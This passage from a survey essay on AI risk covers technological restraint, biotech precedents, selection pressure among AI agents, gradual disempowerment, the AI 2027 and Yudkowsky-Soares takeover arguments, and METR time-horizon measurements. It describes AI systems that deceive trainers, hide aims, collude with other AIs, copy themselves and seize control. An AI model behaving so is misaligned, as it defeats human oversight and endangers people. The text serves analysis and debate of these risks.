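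The forced-choice questions are better evidence, because people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. The answers to them suggest that voters want conditions on AI more than they want it stopped. But in the Future of Life Institute's (2025) survey of 2,000 Americans, a majority expected somebody to develop superhuman AI anyway.

### Grace and Maas on restraint

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks this expectation rests on a mistake about history. Three months before the pause letter, Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, complained that people who feared extinction had spent years trying to design a safe superintelligence while dismissing the idea of slowing down as too ambitious. She argued roughly as follows:

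1. People often assume that somebody will build any technology that is valuable enough.
2. But societies have greatly slowed or declined many valuable technologies because of worries about safety or ethics. Her examples include human cloning, nuclear energy, geoengineering and vaccines against strep A, which US regulators kept out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s although the disease killed 500,000 people a year.
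3. Even when nobody objects, progress can be slow. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.
4. So economic pressure is weaker than people think, and they can make real choices about technology.

The list includes nuclear power, though France gets most of its electricity from reactors, and fracking, though it made the United States the world's largest oil producer. These two examples show that people can slow a technology down in some places, not that they can keep it from existing. Human cloning is a much stronger example of a technology people have held back.

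Grace also disputes that AI is an arms race. In her version of the game, each of two sides can build or abstain. Building costs 1. If only one side builds, it takes 10 from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a chance p that AI destroys everything, and then both sides lose 10 instead. On average, one side gets:

| | The other side builds | The other side abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −1 − 10p | 9 − 20p |
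| Abstain | −10 | 0 |

If the other side abstains, building is the better choice only when 9 − 20p exceeds 0, which means p is below 0.45. If the other side builds, it is better to build only when −1 − 10p exceeds −10, which means p is below 0.9. Between 0.45 and 0.9, each side does best by doing what the other does. Grace works through p = 0.5, where each side gets 0 if both abstain and −6 if both build. At that level of danger, two sides that trusted each other would have no reason to race.

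But the sides may disagree about p. If one side thinks it is 0.1, that side will build no matter what the other does. A rival who thinks p is 0.6 would abstain if the first side did, but since it won't, the rival builds too, so one optimistic side is enough to start the race. The payoffs are invented, as Grace says, and real companies also earn money from weaker systems. Still, her model shows why convincing people of the danger could accomplish what a treaty otherwise would, and why partial success might accomplish very little.

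Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has collected many more possible cases of restraint, about 160 in all, though many still needed checking. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of them. Governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust. Nobody built the bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

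Maas thinks people underestimate how often they hold back a technology, because weapons that were never built are easily forgotten. He is probably right, but his cases have many causes. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, and early electric cars had weak batteries, even if some buyers also thought them unmasculine. Maas acknowledges that restraint reflected real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion in only a few cases. He also names features that made restraint easier, such as a long development path with no profitable products on the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. He finds the first two weak or absent in AI. In 2022 he thought the same of public aversion, but later polls suggest it has grown.

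### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009) conjectured in *The Future of Humanity* that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This technological completion conjecture seems to contradict Grace and Maas.

He named two ways it could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would ever produce it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continued elsewhere. A permanent ban on superintelligence would require the second.

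Bostrom doubts this, because general progress makes neglected technologies easier to develop. Better instruments and wider knowledge eventually leave so little work that "even a tiny effort will succeed". Tegmark told Albergotti, for example, that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so intelligence doesn't inherently need a huge data centre, and that today's developers are using hardware to make up for poor software. As the software improves, more people will be able to build a given system, and a ban on it will get harder to enforce.

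But the conjecture gives no dates. It is compatible with a ban that lasts two hundred years, and with a technology that people know how to build but never use, since Bostrom says that having a capability doesn't imply using it. This makes the conjecture almost impossible to refute, because anyone can say of an abandoned technology that its time hasn't come yet. It matters here mostly as a warning that restraint may need more and more work to maintain. It gives no reason to think that a delay of ten or thirty years would fail.

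### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

The 2023 letter had a successful predecessor. In 1973 the biochemists Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed how to splice genes from other organisms into bacteria. Colleagues worried that the new bacteria might spread antibiotic resistance or carry cancer genes into people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other scientists, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other joined the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

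Researchers complied with the moratorium until the following February, when about 140 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced it with rules. Experiments that seemed more dangerous needed stronger containment, such as sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits.

At first, only reputation enforced these rules. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. Companies were free to ignore them but mostly followed them.

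The moratorium delayed a small set of experiments by about seven months. The rules held some researchers back more. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to make human insulin in bacteria had to work at Porton Down, a British military research site, because the rules required the highest level of containment. The team lost to the start-up Genentech, which used an artificial gene and so faced looser rules.

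Scientists observed the moratorium and largely followed the rules, although in 1977 a team in San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA before the National Institutes of Health had certified it. The agency began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s, as experience showed that most of the experiments were safe. Asilomar shows that scientists can stop for a while to work out precautions, but they never gave up the technology, which soon became a large industry.

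### Edited babies since 2018

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo so that the person's descendants inherit the change. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared it irresponsible to attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad social consensus. The *Statement on Superintelligence* set nearly the same two conditions ten years later.

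In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him. Eric Lander and 17 colleagues from seven countries then proposed a global moratorium in *Nature*, but no treaty followed. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

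National laws are the main restraint on heritable genome editing. Baylis and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, examined 96 countries with relevant policies and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo and none explicitly permitted it. Doctors and fertility clinics that did so would also lose the licences they need to work.

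The norm against having children from edited embryos may have survived mainly because almost nobody has to give up much to follow it. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have a clinic test their embryos and implant a healthy one. He Jiankui's experiment led to three births, and by late 2025 no others had become public. But American start-ups such as Preventive had begun raising money for research on embryo editing. If they can offer parents something that testing can't, the norm will be harder to maintain.

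### Mirror life since December 2024

Many of the molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

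In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about the danger of mirror bacteria. They included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who gave up her work towards a mirror cell. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders not pay for such work, unless new evidence shows that it would be safe. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

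So far only funders' decisions and scientists' reputations enforce the recommendation. Scientists have given up very little by abstaining, because nobody had much use for a whole mirror bacterium and the scientists estimated that making one was at least a decade away, so it is too early to say whether the restraint will hold. It is more impressive as an example of foresight, because the people best able to make a mirror bacterium agreed, when it was still impossible, not to do it.

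Researchers disagree about intermediate steps. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins, would make mirror drugs much cheaper to produce, but it would also bring researchers much closer to making a mirror bacterium. AI developers constantly face this problem, because the systems people want to buy are also steps towards superintelligence.

### AI compared with the three cases

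| | Recombinant DNA | Edited babies | Mirror bacteria | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Little in 1974, large later | Small so far | Almost none | Very large |
| Military value | Some | Very little | Little, except to someone reckless | Large |
| Capable actors | A few, then many laboratories | Many laboratories and clinics | None yet | About ten companies |
| Visible materials | No | No | No | Yes |
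| Easy to verify | No | Only after a birth | No | Partly |

Profit makes restraint much harder. Asilomar came before the biotechnology industry, so the participants were mostly academics who risked a delayed publication. AI companies need to earn back the hundreds of billions of dollars they have spent, and each better model brings in more customers. But if new models were limited, the companies could still sell their existing ones, so a limit would cost them much less than a ban on the whole technology, though it would disappoint investors who put in money expecting superintelligence.

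Military value also counts against restraint. The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them, then ran an enormous secret programme that used the new genetic techniques to make them. But an army has no use for a weapon that obeys nobody. Tegmark argues that the Chinese Communist Party is terrified that a Chinese company will build a superintelligence and overthrow the party. A government with that fear would restrain its companies for its own sake, but it might be willing to run the same project itself.

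Restraint in AI development is easier for now because few companies would have to agree to it. Only about ten can train a leading AI model, whereas thousands of laboratories could edit an embryo. But the leading companies' rivals are only months behind, so an agreement that left those rivals out would not last long.

The strongest reason to think AI can be restrained is that its materials are hard to hide. Genetic engineers use ordinary equipment and supplies that fit in a refrigerator. Training a frontier model takes a building full of chips that come from very few suppliers. Tegmark points out that inspectors could detect such sites from space by the power they use. None of the three biological cases involved materials this easy to detect, so uranium is a closer parallel. This advantage will shrink if developers learn to train powerful models on much less hardware.

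Verifying what a data centre is doing is harder than finding it. From outside, one that is answering customers' questions looks much like one that is training a forbidden model, so inspectors would need access to the chips or to records of what ran on them. The biologists managed with little inspection because scientists want credit for their work. He Jiankui, for example, revealed what he had done by announcing his result. In principle, verification is no harder for AI than for biology, but an AI company can profit from a secret model, for example by using it to do research, so it has less reason to tell anyone.

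### When restraint has worked

In all three biological cases, people gave up little by abstaining, and those who could have gone ahead answered to someone who could punish them, such as a funder, a licensing body or a court. The experts also mostly agreed about the danger before anyone had a large business to protect. None of these conditions holds for AI companies at present. Governments could create the threat of punishment fairly quickly if they wanted to, but not agreement among experts.

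Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that restraint can work when it requires sacrifice. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them within about a decade. More than sixty years later, nine do. Keeping the number down has taken international inspections, control of uranium and plutonium, pressure on countries that tried to cheat, and American promises to defend allies who went without. But these measures mostly stopped countries that were behind, while the leading countries kept their weapons and built more. A limit on superintelligence would also have to stop those in the lead.

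Asilomar and nuclear inspections refute the claim that nobody could stop AI from surpassing people. Both were deliberate, coordinated efforts, so they are still consistent with the weaker claim that AI will surpass people by default.

Human cloning is more of a problem for the claim that humanity will build its successors by default. The United Nations tried to negotiate a treaty against cloning people but in 2005 adopted only a non-binding declaration. Dozens of countries banned it anyway under their own laws, and as far as anyone knows, no one has cloned a person. These countries needed very little coordination because none of them thought a ban meant giving up anything important. Governments could separately reach the same position on superintelligence, but only if they believed that building it would be worse for them than going without, even if a rival might build it first.

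## 2023 to 2025: sudden takeover and gradual loss of influence

Between 2023 and 2025, writers described in detail two ways people could lose control to AI. In a takeover, AI systems seize control against human resistance. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in work, culture and government, even if no AI system rebels. Competition matters to both. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, argued that it could make AI systems dangerous even if nobody wanted them to be.

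### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, took up Butler's idea that machines evolve, but with a stricter definition. The biologist Richard Lewontin had named three conditions that together produce natural selection in any population, living or not. Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet all of them:

1. Variation. Companies, armies and private users want different things, so they will give their AI agents different goals and different rules.
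2. Inheritance. New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy weights, reuse training data and imitate successful rivals. The copying need not be exact.
3. Differential success. Some systems spread more than others, because buyers keep the useful ones and drop the rest.

These conditions guarantee that the population will change, but not that it will change for the worse. For that, Hendrycks needed an argument that selfish systems spread best. He calls a system selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends anything. His argument runs roughly as follows:

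1. Companies give agents broader tasks because their rivals do, and they stop checking work that has been fine for months.
2. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so on average it earns more.
3. Owners see an agent's results more easily than its methods, so they copy the one that earns more.
4. Agents that are awkward to switch off, because a business depends on them or users have grown fond of them, stay in use longer.
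5. After many rounds of this, the most common agents are deceptive, hard to remove and good at gaining power.

Hendrycks doubts that the usual reasons animals cooperate, despite competing, would protect people from AI. Animals help their relatives, but AI systems are more closely related to each other than to us. Animals also return favours, but an AI far more capable than any person would have little to gain from our favours.

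A small advantage is enough if there are many rounds. Suppose that 1 per cent of agents cut legal corners, and that they get 110 new copies for every 100 that careful agents get. The ratio of corner-cutters to careful agents after n rounds is

(1/99) × 1.1ⁿ,

so corner-cutters make up 54 per cent of the population after 50 rounds and more than 99 per cent after 100. Hendrycks imagines generations of AI that last minutes. If a round means a new model every three months, 50 rounds would take more than twelve years, though users can change an agent's instructions every day.

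### Breeders under pressure

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that Lewontin's conditions also cover dog breeding. Breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from having puppies, and so produced many meek and obedient breeds. Selfishness tends to evolve when nobody chooses which animals reproduce. People do choose which AI systems to train, copy and release, so Boudry and Friederich call these systems domesticated. They would worry about systems that "go feral" and copy themselves without supervision. They add that domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight.

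In the invented example, inspection could easily reverse the trend. If inspectors find and withdraw a fraction d of the corner-cutting agents in each round, the agents' advantage falls from 1.1 to 1.1 × (1 − d). If d is above about 9 per cent, the advantage is less than 1 and the corner-cutters die out.

Hendrycks had already replied that competition constrains the breeders. A manager may prefer the careful agent, but if it loses the company business, the manager will switch or the company will lose to a competitor that did. He concludes that it makes little difference whether we call this artificial or natural selection, and that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". Chicken farming supports his argument, since breeders produced chickens that grow so fast that many have trouble walking. Hardly anybody wanted lame chickens, but a farmer who kept a slower-growing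 breed had to charge more for the meat.

But competition can also reward safety. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation, where airlines compete fiercely and flying has become very safe. Passengers hear about crashes and avoid the airlines that have them, while shoppers rarely see how well a chicken could walk. Selection therefore favours harmful traits mainly when buyers can't see them or when other people suffer the harm. Some AI failures are as public as a plane crash, but a system that deceives its owner would be much harder to notice.

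The dispute continued in 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels. They separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without them, and worry that the first could turn into the second. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their main objection to comparing AI with farm animals: farmers select for traits such as milk or fur, which do not make an animal harder to control, but developers select for intelligence, which does make AI harder to control. Boudry replies that chess programs have stayed easy to control. However, chess programs cannot act outside the game as agents can.

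Boudry has a better answer to the objection that no single breeder is in charge now that thousands of users modify open-weight models. He notes that medieval farmers didn't coordinate their breeding either, and they produced many kinds of dog rather than one vicious kind.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) then argued in *Reply to Boudry* that people can judge a complex AI system only by how it behaves, so tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. This point matters most for the calculation above, because inspectors may catch far more than 9 per cent of agents that cheat on expenses but almost none of those that would do something terrible once in a million tasks. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto other computers. Boudry accepts that some systems will probably go feral one day, and he expects a long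 contest like the one with computer viruses, with obedient AI helping the defenders.

Hendrycks's argument is therefore good evidence that competition can reduce safety where inspection is poor. It doesn't show that the most successful systems must be selfish, because the result depends on what people can detect and whether they can act on it without losing too much.

### Why institutions have served people

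People could also lose influence to machines that are not selfish. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes and cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate the second reason because we have never seen a society that didn't need people.

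AI that is better and cheaper than people would remove the need for people. It would also make it harder for people to deliberately steer companies and governments, since a strike has little force if the employer can quickly replace the strikers. Companies and governments would replace people with AI for ordinary competitive reasons.

About 60 per cent of US economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. Much of what businesses produce is therefore for people with wages to spend. If most income went to the owners of AI systems, or to AI-run companies that spent it on more computers, businesses would produce for them instead. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot afford land, energy or food because machines outbid them. In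 their simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task, so rising wages would be poor evidence that all was well.

Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that destroyed its followers would eventually run out of them. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, a harmful idea could keep spreading without human followers. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories about Sydney became training data, and users could later get other companies' models to imitate the character with a few lines of text. This shows that an idea can pass from model to model, but it is thin evidence that ideas can spread without people, because Sydney became famous when people found it interesting and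 shared it.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments needed educated workers and invested in them, which helped bring democracy two generations later. By contrast, rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

### A state that stops living on wages

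Suppose a state collects 100 billion a year, of which 70 billion comes from taxes on wages. Schools and clinics cost it 5 billion and raise wages by 10 per cent, which brings in an extra 7 billion in tax. Even a government that cared only about its budget would pay for them. Now suppose AI replaces most workers, and taxes on wages supply only 10 per cent of revenue. Total revenue might stay the same, or it might triple because AI makes the country more productive.

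| Billions a year | Before AI | After, same revenue | After, revenue trebled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Revenue from wages | 70 | 10 | 30 |
| Gain from schools and clinics, after their cost | +2 | −4 | −2 |
| Revenue lost if a strike halves wages for the year | 35 | 5 | 15 |

In both later cases the schools lose money, and a strike costs the government only 5 per cent of its revenue, compared with 35 per cent before. The government with 300 billion could afford schools more easily than before, but it would no longer have a financial reason to provide them. People would have to rely on its goodwill or their own votes.

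Votes may be enough to make governments treat people well. Pensioners in rich democracies earn few wages and cannot usefully strike, yet governments treat them well because they vote. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it still is. Political scientists disagree about how much oil harms democracy. In a 2011 study covering more than a century, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals.

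But votes count only if the losing side obeys them. A president who wants to ignore an election needs the help of soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that check by doing much of the work of surveillance and policing. This is more dangerous than the change in taxes, because a government made rich by another source of income, as Norway's was by oil, still needs people to enforce its orders.

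Institutions might keep each other in check. For example, a government could tax AI companies and give the money to people who have lost their jobs. The paper argues that this shifts the problem from the economy to the state. People who used to support the state would now depend on it for their income, so it would gain power over them just as they lost their economic power over it. Companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying to keep taxes low.

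### Replies to "Gradual Disempowerment"

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied on LessWrong that he doubted this could happen if developers learned to align individual AI systems cheaply. People would then have AI advisers at least as clever as any AI system they faced. The advisers could warn people that they were losing influence, and owners could tell their systems to protect their influence.

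This is a strong reply to the idea that people would lose control without noticing, but a weaker one to the argument about competition. Two factory owners may both want to keep their staff and have excellent advice, but each will still go bankrupt if only the other automates. Like the laboratories, they need an agreement. Aligned AI could make agreements easier to negotiate and check, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests.

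Greenblatt's reply is also more reassuring for owners than for everyone else. If a few shareholders kept control of the machines, humanity would not have lost control to AI, but most people would lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that even the shareholders would be safe for long. They cite an essay by the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that the English aristocracy owned most of the land at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to factory owners.

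*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that Kulveit and colleagues, like the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a similar account, assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption needs a defence, because mass unemployment or political collapse could cut off the investment, electricity and chips that AI development depends on. An interruption might give people time to regain control.

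Later modelling has not settled how likely any of this is. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the economic part as a flowchart in which capable AI leads to widespread use, then lost jobs, and finally people who cannot afford basic needs. The flowchart helps show where governments could step in, mostly at the later stages, by managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. But it gives no probabilities for moving from one stage to the next. A useful forecast would need them, along with estimates of how quickly employers would replace people and how governments would respond.

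### Takeover in "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. They wrote it as a story, told largely month by month, about an invented American company called OpenBrain. Its main steps are:

1. OpenBrain builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its agents make the company's progress in algorithms 50 per cent faster.
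2. China steals the weights of a newer model early in 2027. Each country now fears that the other will win.
3. AI takes over programming and then research. By September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person.
4. Agent-4 has learned to succeed at its tasks and impress its trainers, but it does not share their aims. People cannot read its reasoning directly.
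5. Researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it.
6. In one ending the committee carries on, because China is only months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people. The government and the army come to rely on the successor, which makes a secret bargain with China's AI and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

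In the other ending, the committee slows down. Researchers go back to systems whose reasoning they can read and build a superintelligence that obeys people, though only a small group controls it. So even in this story, the takeover depends on the committee's decision.

AI 2027 accounts for limits on research speed. In its scenario, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 do the thinking of 15 million ordinary researchers, but progress is only about 50 times as fast because the copies share a limited supply of chips for experiments. Nobody knew in 2025 whether 50 was a reasonable figure. If the true figure were 3, governments and researchers would have years instead of months to find out what was wrong with Agent-4.

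The scenario also requires training to produce aims that conflict with people's, the system to hide those aims well enough to gain power, and officials to trust it after being warned. Each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely, but many other sequences could lead to the same end. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since revised their dates more than once, but most of these premises don't depend on the dates.

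### The argument of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, published a book whose title gives its conclusion. They tell a story of their own, but their argument does not depend on it:

1. Developers do not design what an AI wants. They only train it until its behaviour looks right.
2. An AI trained in this way will end up with wants that produced good behaviour in training but lead elsewhere when it has more options. Evolution made people enjoy sugar because it contained energy, and people then invented sweeteners that contain almost none.
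3. A superintelligence with almost any such wants could satisfy them better by using the Earth's matter and energy for itself. This is instrumental convergence again.
4. It would win a conflict with people. We cannot say how, but we can predict that a chess program will beat a beginner without being able to predict its moves.
5. Developers would get no second try, because the first failure with a superintelligence would kill the people who might have learned from it.

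Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's, everyone will die. Their argument requires that training produce something far from what developers intended, and that we can learn very little about stronger systems from success with weaker ones. It doesn't require a fast intelligence explosion, a race with China or a particular date.

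The comparison with sweeteners only partly supports the book's conclusion. Evolution had no means of inspecting people's brains, predicting sweeteners or correcting the design in advance, whereas developers can test a model on millions of situations and retrain it. But developers can correct only the faults they find, and no test can safely give a system a real chance to take over the world. The book's best point is that having such a chance differs in an important way from every earlier situation. It is uncertain whether good behaviour would carry over, so neither confidence that it would nor near-certainty of death is justified.

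El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*, call the claims in Yudkowsky and Soares's book speculative and object that no existing system had shown that it could improve itself without help. This objection applies to the systems of 2025, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are making a claim about superintelligence, however people build it. Human engineers could build it even if no AI could improve itself without help.

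### What alignment would and would not prevent

The three accounts ask us to accept different things:

| Premise | *AI 2027*, takeover ending | Yudkowsky and Soares | *Gradual Disempowerment* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI greatly speeds up AI research | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| AI acquires aims that conflict with people's | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| AI can overcome determined human resistance | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
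| Competition makes it hard to stop | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Institutions keep replacing people with AI | Needed | Not needed | Needed |

Solving alignment would prevent AI takeover, because a system that tries to do what people want has no reason to seize power from them, even if it could do so easily. Someone might still order an obedient system to seize power on their behalf, but a person would then be in charge.

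Workers and voters could still gradually lose influence even if AI systems are aligned, because alignment makes an AI serve whoever is using it but doesn't make that user need other people. An employer's aligned system will do the accounts as asked, and the accountant will still be out of work. A government's aligned police robots will obey the government. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough and that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

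Gradual loss of influence gives people more warning than a sudden takeover. They can measure the share of income that goes to wages, count the decisions that officials leave to machines, and reverse a policy that is going badly, at least in the early years. A takeover might leave no time for any of that. But gradual loss can also make a takeover easier, because AI systems that already run the power stations and the army would not have to break into them to take control.

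### Narayanan and Kapoor's slower future

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject premises that all these accounts depend on in some form. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in the same month as *AI 2027*, describes current AI, predicts its foreseeable future and advises on how to treat it.

Their prediction depends on distinguishing three stages, which a review in Jotwell illustrates with lawyers. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor think diffusion takes decades, because organisations have to change how they work and have good reasons for caution where mistakes have serious consequences. American factories took about forty years to get the full benefit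 of electricity, since owners had to rearrange whole buildings around small motors. The essay cites an estimate that American adults used generative AI for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, although it seemed to spread much faster than electricity, and 40 per cent of them had used it by August 2024.

The essay also lists many ways to control AI systems besides alignment. Companies can audit a system, monitor it, limit which files and accounts it can reach, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something looks wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of this supervision. They think companies will want it because badly controlled systems make expensive mistakes and because regulators can require it.

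Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, so they deny that a clever system will automatically end up in charge. They expect it to have to prove itself on less important work before anyone gives it money, machines or weapons. They argue that a system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to destroy the world would fail much sooner at a simpler job, such as running a warehouse. This is a good answer to the crudest stories about paperclips, but not to *AI 2027*, in which Agent-4 understands its instructions and performs superbly until it no longer has to. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and think developers can detect and correct it.

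Their view has had mixed success. Much as they predicted, US hurricane forecasters still blend and check the predictions of an excellent AI model. AI proved theorems in 2026, but this does not refute their view, which was mainly about how fast AI would change the economy. However, the slow spread of AI through the economy protects people less from a sudden takeover than from a gradual loss of influence. In *AI 2027*, the danger begins after AI has transformed just one company's research, and an AI laboratory can adopt its own new model the day training finishes.

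The companies have done worst on control, where an effective circuit breaker helps only if a company installs it. They partly admitted this poor record after the Hugging Face break-in.

The dispute with *AI 2027* is also narrower than it looks. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published an article with Kokotajlo and some of his colleagues in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that if such a system arrived and spread within the next decade, the world would not stay normal. They still disagreed about how likely such a system was to arrive and spread that soon.

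The EA Forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* questions how normal the future Narayanan describes would be. In an interview, he seemed to describe chief executives who could leave most or all of a company's big decisions to AI. The post objects that such a system would need to think about as generally as a person does. Relying on it this way would also bring the company close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Narayanan expects the executive to stay in control, and legally that might well be true. But overruling an AI that made better decisions would usually cost the company money, and shareholders could replace an executive who did so.

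## 2025 and 2026: how far AI has passed people, and how much AI research it does

Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with the *AI 2027* team about how soon a strong form of AGI might arrive. Since that scenario appeared, evaluators have kept measuring the length of the tasks AI can finish, and labs have begun to publish how much of their own research AI does. By late 2026 the best models had passed most people, and some of the best, at work that a machine can check. They were much less reliable at messier work, including a large part of AI research.

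### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures ability in human working time. Its researchers introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They had skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and timed those who succeeded. They then gave the same tasks to each model and fitted a logistic curve to the results, a method that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. One way to write the curve is

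P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where P is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the time horizon.

A horizon of 12 hours therefore measures how difficult the tasks are. The model may finish one in an hour, but it will fail about half of them. Most employers need a higher success rate, so METR also estimates the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. In March 2025 this was about a fifth as long as the 50 per cent horizon.

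| Released | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 seconds |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About an hour |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |
| By November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks |

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks by a third in January 2026 and found the same long-run rate, though it did not retest the oldest models. At that rate, a horizon of one hour in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026. Progress was much faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months.

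The individual figures are less exact than they look. Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year felt much too low because Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours. But the 95 per cent interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for some of them it had estimated the human time instead of measuring it. By April, METR was running out of tasks hard enough to be useful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's description of Mythos Preview as "at the upper end" of what METR could measure. METR's November figure, on the new tasks, was close to Cotra's original forecast of 24 hours.

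METR's tasks also suit machines. Most come with clear instructions and can be marked automatically, and reinforcement learning works best on problems like that. Kinniment's team found that models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Models did worse on METR tasks that need more judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

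### The Epoch Capabilities Index

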